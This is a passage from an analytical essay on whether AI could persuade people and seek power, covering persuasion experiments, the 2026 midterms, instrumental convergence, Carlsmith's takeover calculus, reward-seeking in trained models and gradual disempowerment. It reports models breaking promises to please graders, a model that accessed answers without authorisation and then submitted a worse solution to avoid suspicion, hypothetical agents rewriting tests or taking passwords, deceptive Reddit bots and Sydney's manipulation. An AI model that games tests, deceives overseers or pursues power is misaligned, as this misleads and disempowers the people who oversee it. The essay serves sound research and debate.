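A smaller test in the same project is more worrying. During the four weeks of preparation, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This was about five times the effect of the hidden remarks on basic income. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hidden bias changes opinions much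 more when a person asks the AI about the subject. People would bring such questions to Harari's "oracle". But the researchers told participants what to ask, so the effect in ordinary life would depend on how often people ask such questions on their own.

### Why laboratory effects shrink

Most research on AI persuasion forces people to see the message and ignores whether they regard such messages as legitimate, according to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, since people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that getting people's attention is the harder step. He quotes an estimate by Chen's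 group that AI would cost a campaign between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contests with debaters and canvassers, in most cases about ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

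An assistant that people use every day could make up for this fading by repeating itself. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of that is left after a month, and the effects add up. With one conversation a month, the person's opinion would eventually stay between about 7 and 17 points from where it started. But nobody has shown that the effects add up. In Velez's experiment, people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than the rest, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign of a growing effect.

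Participants in an experiment usually hear only one side, whereas voters in an election also hear replies from the other side, friends and newspapers. If two parties used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out, but this would not happen if the assistants most people use all leaned the same way on a question.

### Elections

In 2025, Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears about generative AI and elections were exaggerated, partly because mass persuasion is hard whatever the technology. The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested this argument with much better models. Javaid's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described bots that had learned to sound like a candidate and exchanged personal messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were using such bots to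 hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for results from AI persuasion and found almost none. In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if each worked as well as the open conversation in Velez's experiment, the campaign would gain roughly 35 to 70 votes, which could decide a very close local race but hardly anything larger.

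Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence that the advertisements had little effect, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the advertisements may have helped Republicans somewhat in a bad year. AI-generated advertisements also lack the conversation that made AI so persuasive in the experiments.

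Foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, published in 2024, covered five campaigns. None got above the second level on a six-level scale of how far such operations spread. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, some campaigns had ChatGPT write replies.

The most striking success outside the laboratory came on r/ChangeMyView, a section of the website Reddit where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there written by GPT-4o. The AI ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. It also lied, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, and the study met with an outcry. The result fits the other evidence because people on this forum had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

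Some voters have asked chatbots for voting advice. In a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, 0.51% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Only about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share about elections or voting rose to more than 5% on Election Day.

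Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask Claude to help them choose in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, and a party label may not help them, so an adviser has far more influence than in a presidential race. The figures come from the company that makes Claude and cover what people asked but not how they voted.

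### Attachment to chatbots

Harari also expects intimacy to persuade people where facts fail. People do get attached to chatbots. Lemoine risked his job for LaMDA because he felt something for it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend or partner. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite another campaign to save it, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

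These users organised to protect an AI, and they succeeded for a while. Their campaign shows that attachment to an AI can lead people to act without any superhuman argument. But they were a small minority, and OpenAI eventually retired the model. We also can't tell from users' loyalty to a chatbot whether they would vote or spend their money as it suggested.

Researchers have mostly studied whether AI companionship is good for people. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more signs of emotional dependence. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot can change the opinions of people who depend on it.

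The experiment by Velez and colleagues is again the closest thing to such a test. Among participants who trusted the chatbot before the hidden arguments began, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 among the others. The difference is in the direction Harari would predict, but it could easily be due to chance, and four weeks with a research chatbot is a poor test of what years with a companion would do. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that their AI, which beat human strangers, might not beat people the listener already knows and trusts.

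In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that the AI might be distorting a user's picture of reality, replacing the user's values with its own judgements, or leading the user to act against those values. They found a severe risk of a distorted picture of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and a severe risk of distorted action in about one in 6,000. In a typical example, an AI might confirm a user's unfounded suspicions, or write an emotional message that the user sends to a partner unchanged. Users tended to rate conversations with such risks more highly than other conversations.

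These rates are low, but at one in 1,300, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 77,000 serious cases daily. An AI rated the conversations only for their potential for harm, so the study did not establish how many people were harmed. The favourable ratings matter most for Harari's argument because they suggest that people often welcome this kind of influence and ask for more of it. If so, a company that trains its chatbot to please users could increase this influence without meaning to. However, the influence does not push everyone in the same direction, and neither did the sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

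### Barnes's thresholds in 2026

No published experiment has run Barnes's test for highly competent persuasion, and the available evidence suggests that AI would fail it. To pass, an AI must be preferred by half of ordinary people to all their other sources, even after they are warned that it may be lying. The chatbot in Velez's experiment was useful and gave no such warning, yet people rated their trust in it at only 3.4 out of 5 after four weeks. Moving someone 14 points on a policy question is a much smaller achievement than becoming the source that person trusts most. Linch rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, counting relationship-building and mass persuasion as well as debate.

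AI companions have met the lower threshold for some people, but there is no evidence that half of those who try one form a strong bond, or that the bond gives the companion a partner's influence over their opinions. Assistants have come closer. More than a billion people use chatbots, and many have received enough good answers that they now ask for advice on things they cannot check. But Barnes also required that people let the assistant filter most of their information and find it hard to leave. Only about 2% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey both get news from chatbots and turn to them first for most things, and users can still switch to a competitor. Meeting that part of the threshold depends more on habit and product design than on how well AI argues, so it could happen without AI becoming more persuasive.

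For premise 3, this means that AI can already steer the decision of someone who asks it a question, has no firm opinion and consults no one else, but it cannot yet steer a whole electorate that has other sources and little interest in discussing politics with a machine. Researchers chose the AI's position in nearly all of these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what an AI with its own aims would argue for.

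## Whether AI systems have goals of their own

The mercenary form of premise 4 requires an AI that chooses for itself what to argue for and pursues it against its owners' wishes.

### The knife that decides

At Davos, Harari compared AI to a knife to explain why he calls it an agent and not a tool. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to kill someone, but Harari called AI "a knife that can decide by itself", according to a transcript of the session. He also said that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that the past four years had shown that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive".

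Harari's comparison of AI to mercenaries moves very quickly from a machine that makes decisions to one that might rebel. A system may act without step-by-step instructions. It may pursue a goal, adjusting its actions to reach the same result when conditions change. It may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. And it may seek power, meaning money, access or influence that would be useful for many purposes. A machine with one of these properties need not have the others, and only a machine with all four resembles the mercenaries.

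A thermostat set to 20 °C pursues a goal in a limited sense, because it turns the heating on without further instruction when the room cools, whether the cause is a cold night or an open window. But the householder chose that temperature, and nothing in the device represents the fact that it could hold the temperature more steadily if nobody could reach the dial.

News feeds that maximise engagement pursue that goal in many different situations, because they learn which of millions of posts will keep each user watching. They promoted outrage only as a means to the goal that companies had set, and would have promoted gentler posts if those had kept users watching longer. The feeds changed what millions of people saw without any plan to gain influence over them.

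Software agents are the difficult case. Suppose a developer asks one to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent pursues the developer's goal by reading the files, editing the code, running the tests and trying something else if they fail. If it rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, it has pursued a passing result, which nobody asked for, instead of a working program. If it also takes a password without permission so that it can use a second server, it is seeking power on a small scale to do a harmless job.

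Training can produce unintended goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as running right leads to the coin, the program gets its reward either way, and nobody watching can tell which of the two goals it has learned.

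None of this requires consciousness. A chess program will give up its queen to win a game, and it can beat its opponent without feeling anything about winning. To have goals in this sense, a system needs only some process that compares possible actions by their results and chooses among them accordingly. When researchers write about an AI's motivations, they usually mean the criteria for that comparison. Harari's phrase "the will to survive" implies more than the argument requires. An agent that avoids being switched off only because it has not finished its task may have no reason to keep running once the task is done.

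### Why power is useful for most goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable goal-directed systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means. An AI meant to cure a disease and one meant to sell shoes would both do worse if somebody switched them off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that most of these means are forms of power. An agent that still exists has at least some power to pursue its goals, and it gains more from resources, information and better reasoning.

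Controlling information would also help with either goal. As long as people run the laboratories and the shops, both AIs depend on human cooperation, and influencing what people believe could help them get it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a limited number of states, and asked which behaviour would be best under each of many possible goals. Suppose an agent can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is the better choice for nine goals out of ten. Turner's group proved more general results of this kind for worlds with certain symmetries, in which one choice leaves open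 everything the other does and more.

Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, however. If they can train an AI to stop when told, it has one of the goals that favour being switched off, however rare such goals are among all possible ones. Defenders of the argument can reply that training is not that precise, as the program that ran past its coin illustrates. But then the conclusion depends on how well training works, which a theorem about all possible goals cannot establish.

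The theorem also concerns keeping options open, which is very different from taking control of a country. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent would tend to make if its desires were random. He found that such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself. An agent that spends a year earning money, for example, gives up whatever else it could have done that year, and for many goals this is not worthwhile. Gallow concluded that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

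In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad also criticises instrumental convergence. He notes that a sceptic could challenge other parts of the case for catastrophe, for example by arguing that people would have strong incentives to prevent it, or by asking what "disempowerment" means. He chose instrumental convergence because the leading arguments that AI will seek power, and that making it safe is hard, both rely on it.

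*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches the more moderate conclusion that the thesis contains some truth but often predicts little. People cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless they know what it is trying to do. For example, whether a million dollars or a seat in parliament gives an agent more power depends on its goal. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly complete power, because such power would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives.

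### When an attempt at takeover would make sense

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people who invoke instrumental convergence, including himself in some earlier work, often leave it too vague. Power may be useful to an AI without being worth the attempt to gain it. Carlsmith lists three groups of conditions that an AI would have to meet before it went rogue, by which he means trying to gain power in ways that its makers did not intend.

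The first group concerns agency. The AI has to be able to make, compare and carry out plans, and this planning has to determine what it does in the case at hand. It has to follow a plan through without drifting from it. It also has to understand the world well enough to consider going rogue as an option.

To seek power, an AI also needs at least some goals that concern results in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI told to make a company grow over five years would have enough time, but one with ten minutes to finish a coding task would not, even if taking over a data centre might help it do the task better.

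The last group is about incentives. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She puts her chance of getting away with it at one half, and even if she succeeds she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. If *S* is the value to her of carrying on as before, *V* the value of a successful theft with everything it involves, *F* the value of a failed one and *p* the chance of success, stealing is rational for her only if

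*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Suppose her present life is worth 60 to her, a successful theft 80 and a failed one 0. At even odds, attempting the theft is worth 40, so she doesn't steal. She would do it only if her chance of success were above 75%. If she hated her job and valued her present life at only 30, even odds would be enough. If her present life were still worth 60 but she disliked stealing so much that a successful theft was worth only 50, she would not steal even if she were certain to get away with it.

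Developers can try to shape an AI's motivations, so that it values its ordinary work and avoids deception, and they can limit its options, so that an attempt to take power is likely to fail. Societies control crime in much the same way, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by putting locks on doors. Carlsmith thinks discussion of AI safety has focused too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, and safeguards that would hold however bad an AI's motives were.

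He expects AI agents to meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, by default, because companies are trying to build systems that can plan and carry out long projects. He is much less sure about the incentives. In the classic argument, the AI is so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. With *p* close to 1, how bad failure would be hardly matters, and an AI with many routes can probably find one that breaks none of its own prohibitions. It then needs only a slight preference for a world it controls over the alternative. Without that enormous lead, all the terms of the calculation matter again.

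Harari's Anglo-Saxon mercenaries had incentives of this kind. The country's wealth made a takeover more rewarding, and its people's weakness and divisions made one more likely to succeed. A king with a strong army of his own might have kept the same mercenaries loyal. The story shows the danger of letting hired fighters become the strongest force in a country, but it is not evidence that an AI would have a mercenary's ambitions.

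Carlsmith also describes a broader danger that does not require a single dominant AI. Humans might keep their power only because AI systems do not try to take it, or because active safeguards stop those that try. He thinks this situation would be much harder to avoid than a single dominant AI if AI development continues unchecked. The motives of ordinary AI systems already in offices and ministries would then matter a great deal, even if none of them could take over alone.

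### Promoting strange values in the open

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that an AI with unusual values might do better by promoting them openly than by hiding its aims until it is strong enough to take over, as people who worry about takeover often imagine. Human tastes in things like housing, family size and decoration change all the time. An AI that was cleverer and more eloquent than most people but unable to conquer the world could try to shift these tastes slightly towards its own.

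Grace gives the example of an AI that wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a logo with both, attach it to a cause likely to spread, or invent a slang word. An AI that talks to billions of people every day could also use subtler methods, such as treating its values as obvious or implying that the elite already holds them. Grace reasons that taking over 1% of the world might get an AI 1% of the future in expectation, so it would not have to risk everything on a small chance of getting it all.

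Among accounts of AI with its own goals, this one is closest to Harari's claim, because the AI uses only language and culture. It also fits Carlsmith's framework. The AI would gain less than it would from world domination, but it would have a higher chance of some success and lose little if it failed. Publishing a video also breaks almost none of the rules that developers are likely to have trained into it. Grace points out that such an AI would be easier to notice than one that was waiting to act. But it could start long before any AI was capable of a takeover, and in the worst case people could lose most of what they value before then.

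The AI could also fail because people noticed what it was doing. A company that found its chatbot promoting striped letters would retrain it, so an AI that understood this would have a reason to be subtle. Present evidence suggests that subtle influence is weak. In Velez's experiment, eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed opinions on basic income. But Grace's AI would have more time and many more listeners, and it might choose an issue on which people had no opinion to defend.

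How bad the result would be depends on the AI's values. Grace admits that if people enjoy communicating, and AI gradually makes their symbols satisfy some obscure urge of its own, everyone might be better off. One reader replied that red stripes are a harmless case, but that an AI striving to make all humans spend all their time producing them would be a real problem. Grace says she had not thought the whole argument through at length.

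### Large models as libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Carlsmith and Grace both begin with an AI that has values of some kind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that this is the wrong way to think about large models. They compare large models to writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have written, and to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which condense information from millions of people so that those people can coordinate.

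A price, for example, condenses information about supply and demand. Someone who buys copper does not need to know which mine has flooded or which factory has doubled its orders, because the price reflects both. But much information is lost in condensing, which can do harm. Before 2008, central banks relied on a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Farrell and colleagues think a language model condenses an enormous quantity of human writing in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

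They argue that a chatbot seems like somebody because people find large social systems hard to think about and turn them into characters. People speak of what the market wants, for example, and the law treats companies as persons. People have also always passed on knowledge through invented characters, so "Chatbots are the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit." On their account, a real agent perceives a changing world, acts on it, revises its beliefs and comes up with new goals. They accept that a machine might do all this one day, but they deny that making language models larger will produce such a machine.

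Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, argues that a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even the kind of goal that a thermostat has. It is a probability model of text, and a prompt only changes which text is probable. Telling it to be an agent produces the sort of text that usually follows the description of an agent. He compares worrying that such a system will become an uncontrollable intelligence to having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. In a footnote he half concedes one goal. If a model ran forever, its output would drift towards a fixed long-run pattern in which the prompt no longer mattered, so one could say that its goal is to forget the prompt. He adds that this is not what people have in mind.

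In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They trace the fear of such agents to 1990s science fiction, which predates the technology. In their view, the real singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, which created vast impersonal systems that people have regularly mistaken for minds.

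On their view, AI could still do harm. One of their examples is Chicago's nineteenth-century grain market, which sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good and poor wheat so that it just qualified for a better grade. The farmers believed they were being robbed, but found it hard to organise against rules that looked merely technical. The grading system condensed information and, without any purpose of its own, shifted money and power between groups of people. If AI works like this, premise 4 fails in its mercenary form, but people could still lose influence through systems that have no goals.

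The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers a mind from a fluent chatbot that calls itself "I". It is less convincing when applied to software agents. If a model connected to a company's computers produces a command to delete a file, the file is deleted whether the model intended this or merely continued a text in which an agent deletes files. Shalizi also denies that language models plan or reason, which is hard to reconcile with agents that work through many steps of a software project and change their approach when a test fails.

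Shalizi's argument fits the first stage of training best, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train models on whether they succeed at tasks, and he notes that training on people's ratings aims at something other than reproducing the original text. Farrell and Shalizi reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that training uses optimisation to adjust a model, but that this does not make the finished model an optimiser. That is logically correct. Evolution optimises for reproduction, and many animals never think about having offspring. But evolution also produced animals that hunt, store food and fight for territory, so optimisation can create things that pursue goals, and only experiments can show whether training does.

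### What training has produced so far

Developers train models on tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the result. Training then makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The resulting model might aim at what its developers wanted, or at whatever the grader scores highly. Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker. As with the coin, the two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

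Højmark and colleagues distinguished pursuing a grader's reward from following the developer's wishes by changing what the models believed about each. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that preferred finishing the task. In one test, the copies had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

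| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team used invented documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users. The researchers also tried trivial questions of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, on average across 14 coding tests. Training made comparatively little difference when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

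This is strong evidence that training can give a model an aim that nobody intended, but the aim is narrow. A score comes at the end of a task, so a model that aims only for a high score has little use for power it could not exercise until next year. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this kind of model from one that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining or gaining influence later. Only the second kind would have the long horizon that Carlsmith's conditions require, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two because both do what the grader rewards when it can observe them. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as behavior a model may show on tasks resembling its training but not in ordinary conversation.

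The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project done during a course, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce a measurable reward-seeker. Whether it does may depend on the amount or type of training.

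One proposed explanation is the variety of training tasks. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research presented a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward.

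Doing what the user wants also works nearly everywhere, at least when graders are accurate. The framework therefore supports expecting training to produce general aims rather than separate habits, but which aim results depends on how common each was at the start and how often graders reward the wrong thing. An aim can also be general without being long-range, since a model may look for the grader's preferences in every task but carry nothing over from one task to the next.

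Højmark and colleagues also mention a troubling case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model took account of its supervisors and acted to mislead them. But the deception served its immediate task, and one such case cannot show whether the model would deceive anyone to achieve a goal months away.

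Other research suggests that models are too erratic to carry out long schemes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes. With squared errors, total error equals bias² plus variance, and the share due to variance measures how incoherent the errors are. If the right answer is 10 and a model's answers average 13 with a variance of 16, its total error is 3² + 16 = 25, of which 64% is incoherent.

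The models' errors on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was true even between shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. Their errors tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Farrell and Shalizi cite the study to support their own view.

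The main models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, are now old, and the agents that companies use today stay coherent over much longer tasks. The measure is also limited as evidence about goals. A model that gives a different wrong answer to a chemistry question each time is unreliable at chemistry, but that is weak evidence about whether it would break a promise to please a grader. Højmark's late version of o3 broke its promise in most attempts or in very few, depending on what it believed about the grader, and a difference of 78 points is hardly random. The researchers also found that combining several attempts makes errors more coherent, which gives developers who want reliable agents a way to reduce the inconsistency.

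Humans are inconsistent too. In the same study, Hägele and colleagues also reported a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, AI models, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how incoherent their behaviour was. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as more incoherent. Incoherence makes a long scheme harder to carry out, but it does not rule one out, since humans took over the planet despite being incoherent.

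The experiments do not show whether any AI has kept a goal of its own over months. The Anglo-Saxons in Harari's story could remember in spring what they had planned in winter, but a chatbot often starts a conversation with no record of earlier ones, and its developers soon replace it with a new version. These limits offer less protection than it seems, because every copy of a model shares any bias it learned in training. Its conversations could therefore all push opinion in one direction, even if no copy remembers the others or has a plan. None of these studies found a model using its conversations this way to promote an aim of its own, but none was designed to look for it.

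## How humans could lose influence without any AI seeking power

The other form of premise 4 does not require an AI with plans of its own, because people could hand AI one decision after another to save time and money. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and three co-authors described this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They observe that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Institutions also look after people because they need them to function. A government that let its population starve would soon have no soldiers, clerks or taxpayers. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

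The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may still be getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that humans control falls from 100% to 20%. People then control twice as much as before, but AI systems control the other 80%. In absolute disempowerment, people lose influence even over their own living conditions. If their share of the same economy fell to 5%, they would control half as much as they did at the start, and if it kept falling, they might eventually be unable to feed themselves. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of the thesis, Jedlička (2026) quotes the paper's comparison of people in this position to "cattle in an industrial farm".

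Relative disempowerment would be enough to end human dominance if people could not reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. By that standard, humans could be numerous and prosperous and still have permanently lost control.

### Ideas that no longer need people

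Kulveit and his co-authors apply this reasoning to culture as well as to the economy and the state. Their argument depends on **cultural selection**, the process by which some ideas, stories and practices spread and others die out. Until recently, only people could think of ideas, decide which were worth repeating, and remember them or write them down. A belief that ruined the people who held it therefore tended to disappear. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, could grow only by recruiting outsiders or taking in children, and have almost died out.

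This limit was never strict. A harmful practice can keep growing if it gains people even slightly faster than it loses them. Smoking kills up to half of the people who don't quit, yet it spread around the world because smokers live for decades, long enough to pass on the habit. Sahoo calls the limit a "weak but real guardrail", which seems about right.

AI can now take over each stage of cultural evolution that used to need a person: creating ideas, passing them on and selecting among them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Brinkmann and colleagues on how machines were changing all three. AI systems produce new variants, such as strategies in games. Chatbots pass ideas on, and recommendation programs affect which ideas people learn from one another. One of these changes alone may do no harm. Players of the board game Go, for example, have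 adopted openings that AI programs discovered, but people still tested those openings and kept them because they win games. This human check weakens when machines create an idea, select it and pass it on, because the idea can then spread even if people don't find it useful or don't survive believing it. *Cognition spaces* (2026) adds that ideas can now multiply inside machines quickly and with few resources, and move back and forth between machines and people, in forms no longer closely tied to human interests.

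Kulveit's group also worries about speed. Societies develop defences against harmful fashions slowly. Decades passed between the first cigarette advertisements and the first bans on them. An AI system that invents and tests thousands of variants in a day could find one that works on people long before anyone had learned to resist it.

Their example of an idea that exists partly in machines is Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Sydney told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Nobody had programmed this character. Users tried to provoke it, and within weeks articles and posts about it were all over the internet, where developers collect text to train new models. Researchers later found that they could easily prompt models from other companies to behave like Sydney. Sahoo concludes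 that AI training, rather than humans, had spread this piece of culture.

Sydney is a poor example of culture escaping human selection, because people did most of the selecting. They coaxed the persona out, wrote about it because readers were fascinated, and asked later models to imitate it. A model that plays Sydney on request has learned about a famous character, much as it has learned about Hamlet. The case does show that an AI's behaviour can enter the training of other companies' AIs without anyone deciding that it should.

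### A worked example

A small calculation can show how the limit might give way. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that in each round, every copy of an idea leaves *h* copies on average if a human decides whether to pass it on, and *m* copies if a machine does. If machines handle a share *a* of all transmission, the idea grows in each round by a factor of

(1 − *a*)*h* + *am*.

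Let *h* be 0.8 and *m* be 1.3, so the idea does badly with people and well with machines. The factor is then 0.8 + 0.5*a*, which exceeds 1 when *a* is above 0.4.

| Machine share of transmission | Growth factor per round | Copies after ten rounds, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 107 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 349 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 1.1 | 2,594 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 6,192 |

In this example, people reject the idea as firmly in the last row as in the first, but it spreads anyway. The change is also easy to miss, because the machine share can rise from zero to 40% while the idea still dies out, only more slowly.

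An idea that does badly with people and well with machines starts to spread once the machine share of transmission exceeds (1 − *h*)/(*m* − *h*). If an idea is so ruinous that *h* is only 0.3, machines have to handle more than 70% of transmission before it spreads, so the worst ideas are the last to spread. Good ideas can die out for the same reason. One with an *h* of 1.1 and an *m* of 0.7 begins to die out once the machine share passes 25%, even though people still like it and would have sustained it on their own.

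To use the model in practice, researchers would first have to measure *a*. AI's share of web pages is a poor substitute because it does not show which ideas people adopt. The right measure would track particular ideas and record how often people adopted each one from another person and how often from a machine.

Researchers would also need *h* and *m* for the same idea. One experiment measured something similar and found that GPT-4 preferred AI-written product descriptions far more often than people did, but it compared ways of describing a product rather than ideas about how to live. Researchers could give the same texts to a chain of people and a chain of models, have each member retell or recommend them to the next, and count which ideas survive. They would have to repeat this regularly, since *m* can change whenever a company retrains its model and *h* can change as people get used to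 an idea.

Even good measurements of *h* would not show whether an idea spreads poorly among people because they dislike it or because it harms those who adopt it. Only the harm makes its spread dangerous, and a harmful idea that people enjoy could have an *h* above 1 and spread without machines.

The model also assumes that people and machines constantly exchange ideas. Suppose instead that neither group passes an idea to the other, and that people start with 60 copies of it and machines with 40. After ten rounds, people hold about 6 copies and machines about 551. The total has grown more than fivefold, even though almost everyone has dropped the idea. Humans could ignore such an idea unless the machines acted on it, for instance when screening job applications or advising a ministry.

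### Stronger ideologies and weaker conversations

Machines can also help an idea spread by making the people who promote it more persuasive. In *Persuasion Tools*, written two years before ChatGPT came out, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2020) imagined several kinds of tool, including chatbots that companies would first build to keep users talking and then retrain to persuade them, and a "coach" that would follow a conversation and tell its user what to say next. He pointed out that such tools need not be very powerful to matter. In the worked example, a tool that raised an ideology's growth factor by 10%, from 0.95 to 1.045, would make it start to grow when it had been slowly dying out.

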